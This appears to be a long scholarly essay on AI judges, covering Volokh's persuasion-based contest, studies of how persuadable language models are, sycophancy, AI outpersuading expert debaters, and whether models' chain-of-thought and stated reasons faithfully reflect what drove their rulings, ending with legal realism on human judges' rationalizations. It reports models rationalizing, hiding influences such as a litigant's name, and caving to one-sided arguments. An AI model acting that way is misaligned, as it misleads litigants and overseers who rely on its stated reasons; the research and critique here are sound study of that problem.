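A retired judge may agree with an opinion because the law supports it or because its rhetoric swayed her. Volokh's contest counts her agreement in either case, and so does the rule his program would use to choose a result. The main objection to his proposal is that any system that selects for persuasiveness also selects for rhetoric.

*Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re, 2024) uses "rhetoric" to mean efforts to persuade people rather than to show them what the facts and reason support. Re gives the example of a catchy jingle, which may sell breakfast cereal better than a full account of its health benefits. In a judicial opinion, rhetoric might be an appeal to the reader's prejudices, or pages of easy prose that pass over a gap in the argument.

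### When the better-written side wins

Suppose an opinion's persuasiveness is the sum of its merit (how well the law and the facts support the result) and its rhetoric (how much the writing adds). In a close version of the deposit case, the best opinion for the tenant scores 0.60 for merit and 0.05 for rhetoric, a total of 0.65. The best opinion for the landlord scores 0.50 for merit and 0.20 for rhetoric, a total of 0.70. The program picks the more persuasive opinion and so rules for the landlord, although the tenant has the better case.

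This happens whenever the weaker side's lead in rhetoric (here 0.15) is larger than the stronger side's lead in merit (here 0.10), so close cases are the most vulnerable to it. If the merits had been 0.80 and 0.30, the landlord's better rhetoric would not have changed the outcome.

Merit and rhetoric are harder to separate in real opinions, since a clear explanation of a good legal point is partly both. The example also depends on one side having more rhetoric than the other. If the program wrote equally well for both and each opinion gained 0.20, the tenant would win by 0.80 to 0.70. Re describes a similar, optimistic future in which AI gives every party the best possible brief and differences in lawyers' talent stop mattering. But equal skill may not produce equal rhetoric, because a writer can make a tenant with a new baby more sympathetic than a property company, whichever of them the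 law favors.

Searching for the best opinion may make persuasiveness a less reliable sign that a ruling is right. Once a program like Volokh's Judge Robby has found the strongest legal points for the landlord, any gains from further drafts probably come from better presentation.

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, criticizes the persuasion measure with a different, less damaging example. A rule bans vehicles from a park, and a father is pushing a stroller there. A reader feels sure he should not get a citation. After reading a superb opinion against him, she thinks the case is fairly close but still sides with him. A one-line opinion in his favor doesn't change her view at all. Hasday concludes that the first opinion was persuasive but wrong and the second unpersuasive but right. But by Volokh's definition, the first opinion did not persuade the reader, because she still disagrees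 with it. The example would be a problem for Volokh's test only if the superb opinion convinced her that the father should get a citation.

Volokh's defenders can reply that lawyers already use rhetoric to persuade judges. Re accepts that human writers use the same techniques, and a judge who hears a brilliant advocate against a dull one faces the same scores of 0.70 and 0.65. Experienced evaluators may also discount rhetoric, as Volokh expects. In the example, they would have to discount more than a third of it for the landlord to lose, because discounting exactly a third reduces the landlord's lead in rhetoric to 0.10 and the two sides tie.

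An experiment could test both replies. Researchers would take cases on which nearly all experts already agree, have an AI and skilled lawyers each write the best opinion they can for the wrong side, and count how many new evaluators each opinion persuades. If the AI's opinions persuaded no more evaluators than the lawyers' did, the comparison with human advocacy would hold. If they persuaded many more, the contest would be rewarding the AI for a skill that courts should not want in a judge.

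### How easily models are persuaded

Volokh's program also reads and rates its own opinions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as readers whom someone else was trying to persuade. Their findings therefore bear on how an AI would decide a case, but are little evidence of whether its prose would sway a panel of retired judges.

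Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeal cases in which at least one judge had dissented, on the theory that competent lawyers could disagree about them. Five each came from the US federal appeal courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each from a different advocate, and named the winner. They tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, in about 24,000 trials.

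They assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the advocates made no difference to a judge, each would win about half the time. The persuadability score measures how far a judge departs from that:

p = |m_1 − m_2| / (2n)

where m_1 and m_2 are the numbers of wins for two advocates who met n times. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the advocates' identity made no difference, and 0.5 means that one of them always won. To get an overall score, Suttle and Lillis averaged across all the pairs of advocates.

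Every judge set-up was persuadable. Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The lowest overall scores probably exaggerate the effect a little, because the formula doesn't account for which advocate is ahead. With about 100 trials per pair, luck alone would produce a score of roughly 0.04.

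These wins were not necessarily mistakes, because split cases have no agreed answer and the stronger advocate may have made better legal points. To test whether legal content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself, giving only one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. So legal content has some effect, but they could not say how much it matters compared with style. Some other patterns in the models' decisions are harder to defend. All four Qwen set-ups tended to favor whichever side made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to favor the side that made fewer.

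Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and to pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did. But the models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did. The models may be responding to something that lawyers don't consider important. This is uncertain, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance would produce. Such low agreement also raises doubts about Volokh's contest, which relies on what experts find persuasive, although his evaluators would be far more experienced.

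A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The 58% came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, a small model that had the lowest persuadability score. It seems to have resisted the better advocate mainly because it could not tell which one was better. The large commercial models did best, at 11% to 18%, though models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same.

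Models were often much easier to sway when they read only one side's argument. In another test, each judge model first decided the case with no arguments, then read a GPT-5.1 argument for the side it had ruled against. One Qwen model switched in 93% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in about a tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its higher reasoning setting, switched in 11% of trials when the prompt left out its earlier answer, but in 55% when the prompt included it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models pick up when developers train them to be helpful. When a model reads two opposing arguments, there is no single user to agree with. Volokh's formula rates each opinion separately, so a designer might do better to have the program compare opposing opinions side by side.

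His program would avoid part of the problem, since it would write every opinion itself instead of relying on GPT-5.1 for one side and GPT-4o for the other. But it would still read the parties' briefs. In *Judge Dread?* (2026), Suttle worries that a model that is too easily persuaded gives an advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate. He and Lillis do not know whether models are more persuadable than human judges, he says, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges. He also describes a study that favors the machine, in which Posner and Saran found that sympathy for the defendant influenced GPT-4o less than it influenced real judges.

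### Whether expert readers would resist

Human evaluators might be fooled too, since AI can now out-persuade elite debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had participants rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

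The AI's advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

That makes the result hard to apply to judicial opinions. A human judge can take weeks over an opinion and make it as long as she likes, so the AI would lose what appears to have been its main advantage. The participants were also not legal experts, and they were discussing policy with someone who argued only one side. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But a retired judge knows far more about law than a well-informed member of the public, so nobody can safely extend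 that trend to judges. The study mainly undermines the assumption that a trained human persuader will outperform a machine.

Experts have caught serious faults in machine-written judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment in a made-up case. The models did well enough on the questions, but none passed the written judgment. Their weaknesses included invented material, citations to the wrong legal provisions and poor logic. A judgment that cites the wrong provision can still read well, so an examiner has to check the citation to find the error.

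The researchers also had AI models grade the answers, and the grades often differed from the official committee's. Volokh's program would use its own ratings to choose who wins, so this disagreement may matter more to his proposal than the models' failing the exam. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik-11B, all from 2025. The persuasion experiments of 2026 used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may make fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to spot.

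The contracts professors who preferred the AI's answers in a blind contest also flagged fewer of them as harmful, which is some evidence that experts prefer better answers. But the same professors made both judgments, so an error that none of them noticed would have made the AI look better on both measures. In a blind comparison of full judicial opinions, someone would need to separately check every citation and every reference to the evidence before the organizers count the evaluators' votes.

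### When every result has a convincing opinion

An expert's agreement is weaker evidence that a ruling is right if wrong rulings would often persuade her too. Suppose that before reading an opinion, an evaluator thinks the ruling has a 50% chance of being right. If 90% of right rulings and 30% of wrong ones come with opinions that convince her, a convincing opinion raises that chance to 75%. Now suppose that AI writes so well that 85% of wrong rulings convince her, while the figure for right rulings stays at 90%. A convincing opinion then raises the chance only from 50% to about 51%.

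Re predicts that ordinary readers, who will use AI in their own lives, will realize that a judge could have asked it for an equally polished opinion the other way. Many will then stop reading opinions and judge a decision by who made it, which groups applaud it and what trusted commentators expect it to lead to. Courts would start to look like legislatures. Re argues that law has always depended on persuasive argument being scarce. Making a good case against a clear rule takes time and money, so people seldom try. If good arguments take almost no time or money to produce, cases that now seem easy may start to look hard.

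Re offers this prediction alongside more hopeful ones. It assumes that AI can make almost any result in a contested case look sound, even to a reader who checks. In a clear case, though, an opinion for the wrong side still has to misstate something, and AI also makes the misstatement easier to catch. The cynicism Re describes would be most justified in close cases, which are also the ones where rhetoric can change who wins.

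As a remedy, Re imagines a rule requiring an approved AI tool to write a dissent in every case, ideally before the court decides. The organizers of Volokh's contest could likewise give evaluators the strongest opposing opinion along with each entry. A retired judge who admired the opinion for the landlord would then see what it had left out. Re worries that readers may side with whichever opinion they read first or last, as some of the models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment did. The organizers could vary the order to see whether the votes change.

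### Measuring accuracy without persuasion

Hasday would drop persuasiveness and measure accuracy directly. He starts with baseball, where human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong and even opponents of robot umpires admit that the machines are more accurate. There is no such agreement about the accuracy of any AI judge. Hasday doubts that a panel of retired judges could create it, because people would disagree about who the experts are.

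Hasday proposes instead to measure how often higher courts agree with a judge. A court system would assign cases at random to human and AI judges at the same level, and human judges one level up would review a random sample of the decisions. His example is the US Board of Immigration Appeals, where at most 23 members each decide around five appeals per working day. Some members could move up to a new reviewing court, and AI judges could take their old seats. If the reviewing court agreed with the AI judges more often than with the remaining human members, he would call the AI judges more accurate.

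This has the great advantage of using real cases, but rhetoric could still affect the results. The reviewing judges would presumably read the lower court's opinions, and a well-written one could persuade them to uphold a bad ruling. They could avoid this by deciding each case from the papers before reading the opinion. Hasday also suggests counting how often the losing side appeals, on the theory that people are less willing to pay to challenge an accurate decision. But a persuasive opinion could also convince a landlord not to appeal a case he should have won.

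Hasday's other approach is to have the machine predict how each judge in a district would rule and then issue the ruling that most of them would give. He relies on the Condorcet Jury Theorem. If judges decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of a three-judge group will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of an eleven-judge group about 75%. The theorem requires a choice between two outcomes, such as whether to dismiss a case. If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong.

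Even working out what the majority would decide can be difficult. In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, while judge C is certain to deny it. If the machine gives each judge one vote, the motion is granted two to one. But if the court assigned the case to one of them at random, the chance of a denial would be five in nine. Hasday prefers the second method in theory, but warns that it may give too much weight to the most predictable judges.

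This approach keeps rhetoric out of the machine's choice, since nobody has to rate an opinion. But the machine learns from the decisions of human judges, who hear advocates' rhetoric. The approach also depends on those judges continuing to decide cases independently. If they began to consult the machine before ruling, its predictions would increasingly reflect its own influence on them.

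## Whether a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer

Hasday's methods measure how often a machine gets the result right, but they don't test whether its stated reasons played any part in reaching that result. Nobody could run such a test on Judge Baker, who tossed a coin and then wrote a sound opinion, because she cannot forget the case and decide it again. A language model can decide the same case many times without remembering its earlier decisions, so researchers can change one detail each time and see how the result and the reasons change.

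### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the output. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, and correct if what it states is true. Suppose a model rules for the tenant and writes that faded paint is ordinary wear. That explanation is plausible and correct, but it is unfaithful if the model ruled that way because of a surname. Another model might have learned a false rule that landlords may charge for fading, applied it, and written exactly that, in which case its explanation is faithful but incorrect. The second mistake is much easier to correct on appeal because the explanation states it.

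Someone who holds the text view of justification can mostly ignore faithfulness. On the causal view, a ruling without it isn't justified at all.

Most tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) call what they measure "behavioural faithfulness" and warn that a model could have it even if its internal process differs from the one its text describes.

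### Reasons written before and after the answer

Many models write a working draft, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This draft can affect the answer, whereas an explanation requested afterward cannot. But the order of writing doesn't determine whether the reasons are faithful, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model may ignore reasoning it wrote first, and reasons written after the answer was inevitable may still accurately describe how the model reached it.

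A model that drafts its reasoning before writing an opinion may not disclose the same influences in both. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether such models acknowledge hints planted in the questions, and found that they did so at different rates in their drafts and their final answers. A judge who sees only the opinion could miss an influence that the draft mentions.

Asking for reasons can also change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices in an affordable-housing experiment with three models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found similar shifts when some models chose between risky options, though GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable. So the outcome of a case may depend on whether a court clerk asks the model for the result or the reasons first.

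### Changing only a litigant's name

One test is to add a detail to the question that should not affect the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models frequently gave answers that followed a social stereotype and justified them without mentioning the detail that had influenced them.

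In the deposit case, a tester could adapt Volokh's check for prejudice by running the file 100 times with the tenant named James Smith and 100 times with the tenant named Jamal Washington, changing nothing else. If Smith wins 90 times and Washington 70, the name has reduced Washington's wins by about 20 in every 100. If all 200 opinions discuss wear and damage and none mentions the name, they omit something that affected the result. The test cannot show which of Washington's 30 losses were due to his name.

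For *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, each in two versions that differed in a detail they considered irrelevant. They gave the cases to 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Changing a name altered 0.9% of decisions in the legal cases and 3.7% in criminal justice. But changing only punctuation or a single synonym altered about 5%, so neither figure is evidence that the names mattered.

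The results were more worrying in cases built from real records. Basu and Chakraborty took charges, ages and prior offenses from a dataset on COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of 200 name swaps, though the margin of error includes 5%. It changed 14% of its decisions when they altered the source of the risk assessment, and 16% when they rephrased the case to stress rehabilitation or reoffending. Each of the last two figures comes from only 50 cases, but both are clearly above the noise.

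These counts also don't show whether each change helped or hurt Washington. If a model changes 5% of its decisions, the changes could be random and help him as often as they hurt him, or they could all go against him, which would be discrimination.

The models gave a brief rationale with each decision. Basu and Chakraborty automatically compared the rationales in the 140 pairs of cases where the decision changed, and found that the rationale had also changed in 80% of them. They call these changes "reasoned", but that label is too generous, because the two cases in each pair differed only in a detail the researchers had chosen as irrelevant. The detail's influence is harder to detect when the rationale changes with the decision, because each rationale fits its own decision and a litigant normally sees only one.

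*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more reassuring test on real court files. It examined a tool that helps reviewers check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The researchers ran 155 cases through the tool eight times each, using names that suggested different races and genders, and its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. They think there was little room for bias because the tool answers narrow factual questions with quotations from the file. There is more room for bias in deciding whether a paint mark is ordinary wear.

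Even when a planted cue clearly affects a model's answer, it can be hard to decide whether the explanation acknowledges the cue. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to judge the same reasoning. One rated it faithful 69.7% of the time and the other 82.6%, although both ranked the models in the same order. A published faithfulness rate therefore depends partly on the person or method judging the explanations.

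### Labels that change the reasons

A model's stated reasons can also change while its answer stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) asked five small open models to compare two summaries of a document and explain their choice. In most trials, the summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they differed little. The researchers then added labels, some of them false, attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software. When a false label left the verdict unchanged, the explanation's wording still shifted toward the label in roughly 43% of cases for one model and a quarter to a third for another, according to an automatic scorer. For the other three models, the rate was about 10% or less.

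Tapwal and colleagues also tried a remedy. The model first writes notes on each summary, with quotations but no verdict. The software then locks the notes, and the model has to score the summaries from the notes alone. When the researchers revealed the true labels after a first judgment under false ones, models with an ordinary prompt changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for models with locked notes. Simply telling models to consider set criteria before deciding made them more vulnerable to a summary padded with repetition than an ordinary prompt did.

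A court could borrow the idea by having the model quote the lease and describe the photographs before asking it who should win, but the court should not expect the same improvement. With locked notes, the models declared 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie, and a judge cannot declare a tie in a $1,100 dispute. The study also covered only summaries and reported no margins of error.

### Asking the question backward

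Arcuschin and colleagues found a way to expose unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did far better on one question than on the other and its errors matched its general leaning toward yes or no on that type of question.

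In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered no again, incorrectly, reasoning that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Each chain of thought looks reasonable by itself. A model might do the same in the deposit case. If asked whether the landlord may keep the $1,100, it might answer no because fading is wear. If asked whether the tenant should get the money back, it might also answer no, because the tenant has no photographs from the first day of the lease.

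The rates ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All of these models are now old, but some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the inconsistencies may arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts. In that case, the stated reasoning would reflect how the model reached its answer, even though the facts it recalled were inconsistent.

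### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

If a model's reasoning produced its answer, damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and prompted the model to answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of five sentences, the other four probably did not affect it.

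How much the reasoning mattered depended heavily on the questions. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions.

In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem required it to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6%, and because 6% was not among the choices, it picked 4.67%. The written arithmetic clearly had some effect on the answer. The researchers also replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots to test whether extra computation alone would improve the model's accuracy, and it did not.

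Reasoning text seems to matter most when a model cannot reach the answer without it. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, but accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it. A deposit case about one faded wall is probably closer to the science questions, since the model may have decided for the tenant before it writes any reasoning. A dispute over forty invoices, with a statutory penalty and interest from different dates, is closer to the algebra because the total depends on intermediate calculations.

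Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks, presumably because they could answer more questions without it. As models improve, they will need written reasoning to decide fewer cases, and their opinions in the rest may become better argued but less informative about how they decided.

### Whether the reasons predict other rulings

A faithful reason should also predict what the model will do when the facts change. If the tenant won because fading *after several years* is ordinary wear, then shortening the tenancy to two months should help the landlord, while changing the color of the paint should not affect the ruling. A tester can make each change separately and ask for a new ruling.

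Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons given by six small open models. The models chose between short profiles to answer questions such as which film's director died later, and explained why they had rejected a rival profile. If a model objected that a profile did not mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence that did and asked again. For comparison, he also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Similarly, if a model ruled against a landlord and gave his failure to file photographs as the reason, a tester could add photographs and see whether he now wins.

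For three of the models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did. For the other three, or when there were more options, the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. Even an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned. About 32% of the specific objections were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing information. A landlord wrongly told that he filed no photographs would have a good ground of appeal but still wouldn't know why he lost.

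Legal rulings usually rest on a named rule. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether changing the rule changes a model's verdict. They gave seven open models the facts of European human rights cases and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, which protects private life. Then they asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture, on the same facts. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models they checked.

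A verdict that stays the same can be correct, since a state may have violated both articles or neither. The more telling comparison used confidentiality agreements, where the researchers could pick out cases in which two clauses required opposite answers. A model that followed the clause would always change its verdict in these cases, but the six models tested did so 50% to 67% of the time. However, each model had only twelve such cases, and the models were not very accurate to begin with. A model that tries to apply the clause but misreads it fails this test just as one that ignores it does.

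Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone. This changed at most 22% of answers. This low rate is weak evidence that the stated reasons don't reflect what produced the answers, because the surrounding text might still have contained the legal point, and a good lawyer would give the same answer under either name.

### What an omission proves

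In the invented test described earlier, Smith won 90 times in 100 and Washington 70, and no opinion mentioned the name. The reasons about wear could still be genuine, even though they left out the name. If the tester puts crayon on the walls and Smith then wins 4 times in 100 and Washington twice, the condition of the walls makes a difference of 86 wins for Smith and 68 for Washington, far more than the name does. In that case, the model was responding to both the wear cited in its opinions and the name.

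*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because explanations are always selective and people also leave out some of the causes of their decisions. This defense works well for causes that a reader would take for granted, but it works badly in Washington's case because the opinion leaves out his name, the one influence that should have had no effect.

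Tests that remove a reason can also make one that mattered look irrelevant. Suppose the tenant wins both because fading is wear and because the landlord missed the deadline for listing his deductions, and either reason would be enough. If the tester deletes either one from the file, the tenant still wins, so each reason looks irrelevant even though together they explain the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that whenever several factors would each suffice, no single one counts as necessary. Judges often give alternative grounds for a ruling, so a tester would have to remove the reasons together as well as separately.

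*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit the explanations models give of themselves, partly because runs can differ, so a single run cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. It also argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The long list of numbers computed at each token is called a hidden state. A researcher can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether the model will answer yes. If the probe succeeds before the model has written any reasoning, the hidden state already contained information about the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues ran such probes and found that the leaning toward yes or no was partly present before the reasoning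 began. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the models were rationalizing.

Another technique, the logit lens, applies the model's own final step to an earlier hidden state to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Sadhu and colleagues used it after each sentence to find when the legal verdict stopped changing. The models had always named the legal rule by that point, and often did not mention it again. But the prompt had told them to name the rule, and the first reading came only after the first sentence, so we can infer very little from the order.

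Sadhu and colleagues also describe two other studies from 2026. Wenkai Li and others studied nine models and found that the answer readable from the hidden states matched the answer in the text at only 61.9% of the reasoning steps. Daniel Scalena and others found that once an answer has stabilized, further reasoning often has little effect on the answer's probability.

This is better evidence than the opinion alone, but information can be present in a hidden state without affecting the answer. To show that the information affects the answer, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes, a method known as activation patching. Sadhu and colleagues recommend this method for studying legal rules but did not try it. Until someone does, there is little direct evidence of how a model uses a statute while it decides a case.

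### Building the reasons into the decision

Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras would avoid the problem by designing the system differently. Their *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (2026) is about regulation, such as pollution limits, where officials must trade off one group's interests against another's. They argue that if an agency asked a single language model to decide and then explain its reasons, nobody could tell whether those reasons had determined the decision or were an attempt to support it afterward. They consider such a model even harder to scrutinize than a human regulator.

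One proposal is to build a separate AI model for each group with a stake in a decision, then combine the groups' preferences under a published rule to produce a recommendation. If the decision is where to put several polluting power plants, a simple majority rule might put them all in one neighborhood, while a rule that gives more weight to the people who would suffer most might spread them out. The explanation for the recommendation is the rule and the preferences it combined. A human regulator could reject the recommendation, but might have to publish reasons for doing so. The proposal comes from a commentary, and nobody has built the system.

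Courts could not copy it directly, because the tenant should get the $1,100 back even if landlords outnumber tenants. But they could still have a model supply the inputs and a visible rule make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty tested a similar arrangement, in which a model filled in a short form about each case and a few lines of ordinary code turned the form into a decision. Irrelevant details then changed fewer decisions in seven of nine models, and in one of them the share of decisions changed fell from 5.5% to zero. The share stayed at 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently.

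In the deposit case, the model might fill in a form with how long the tenant stayed and whether the marks are fading or scuffs. The code would return the money for fading after several years, and everyone would know that this rule had produced the result. But the model would still have to choose between "fading" and "scuffs" from the photographs, and the tenant's name could influence that choice as easily as it could influence the ruling.

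## Whether human judicial opinions are rationalizations too

A tenant's name could influence a human judge as well, and her opinion would not mention it either. Nearly a century ago, American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that judges often reach their results in ways their opinions do not describe. Defenders of AI judges now use that claim to argue that if people accept human opinions that are rationalizations, it seems unfair to reject a machine's opinion for being one.

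### The hunch and the opinion

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, described how he decided hard cases in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch about the right result. Then he looked for reasons that would satisfy him and withstand criticism. As a young lawyer, he had scorned judges who worked like this and laughed at Judge Bridlegoose, the Rabelais character who settles lawsuits by throwing dice. But Hutcheson's hunch came after he had read the file, so different evidence might have given him a different hunch, whereas evidence had no effect on Bridlegoose's dice or Judge Baker's coin.

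Jerome Frank, who later became a federal appeals judge, made the claim more general in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He argued that judges mostly think as other people do, starting from a tentative conclusion and working backward to premises that support it. Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, suggested in *Some Realism about Realism* (1931) reading an opinion as a lawyer's argument for a decision the court has already made.

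In the strong version of the realist claim, judges would reach the same results if they didn't have to write opinions. In a more moderate version, intuition suggests a result and writing the opinion tests it. People often credit Frank with the strong version, along with the saying that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast, but his book also says that a sane person who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it and look for another. Llewellyn became more moderate too. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that appeal courts are fairly predictable, partly because several judges decide together and have to publish an opinion.

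### Two generals and one war crimes case

Because researchers cannot rerun a case with the same judge, they can instead give different versions of it to different judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, did this with US federal judges, who had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing war crimes. The only legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. The general's help was not specifically directed at them.

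Some judges received the case of General Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Others received the case of General Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed. Neither attitude was relevant to guilt. The researchers also varied the precedent. In one version, an earlier decision required specific direction, and in the other it rejected that requirement, but neither decision settled the new case.

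Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Spamann and Klöhn studied only 32 judges. Seven of the 17 who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction, so about 13 of the other 15 must have upheld Vuković's.

The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces the judges' written reasons, which mostly read like ordinary legal argument. Nine judges discussed the precedent that favored the defendant, and seven of them explained why they did not have to follow it. Several called the key passage dicta, meaning remarks the earlier court did not need for its decision. Spamann and Klöhn report that no judge's reasons mentioned the defendant's characteristics. That is almost true, but one judge who upheld Horvat's conviction referred in passing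 to "whatever remorse he expresses".

The size of the gap is uncertain. At least three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their reasons support the opposite result. Two judges who voted for Horvat gave no reasons, and one of them wrote only that there was not enough time. Correcting the three mistaken votes and excluding the two unexplained ones would reduce the gap to about 33 points.

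Later experiments support only part of the result. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the study to 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the original Americans. They again estimated that sympathy had more effect than precedent, whose effect was barely detectable. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. So it remains unclear how much judges favor people they like. The more consistent finding is that the law affected decisions in these cases less than a reader of judicial opinions would expect.

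A judge's stated reasons can also leave out an influence that few people would object to. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling, and most have said in surveys that such decisions have little or no influence on them. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 Chinese judges the war crimes case and found that a strong precedent influenced their decisions even when they did not cite it.

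### How judges fit reasons to results

A judge swayed by something improper still has to write an opinion justifying her decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how Chinese judges do this. In one of their cases, judges awarded a tenant more money for a delayed move-in if they had read that the landlord had a poor moral character. The judges justified biased results by interpreting legal standards to fit, disputing whether a law applied, finding or denying causation, and drawing different conclusions from the same facts. The bias is hard to spot because honest judges also do these things.

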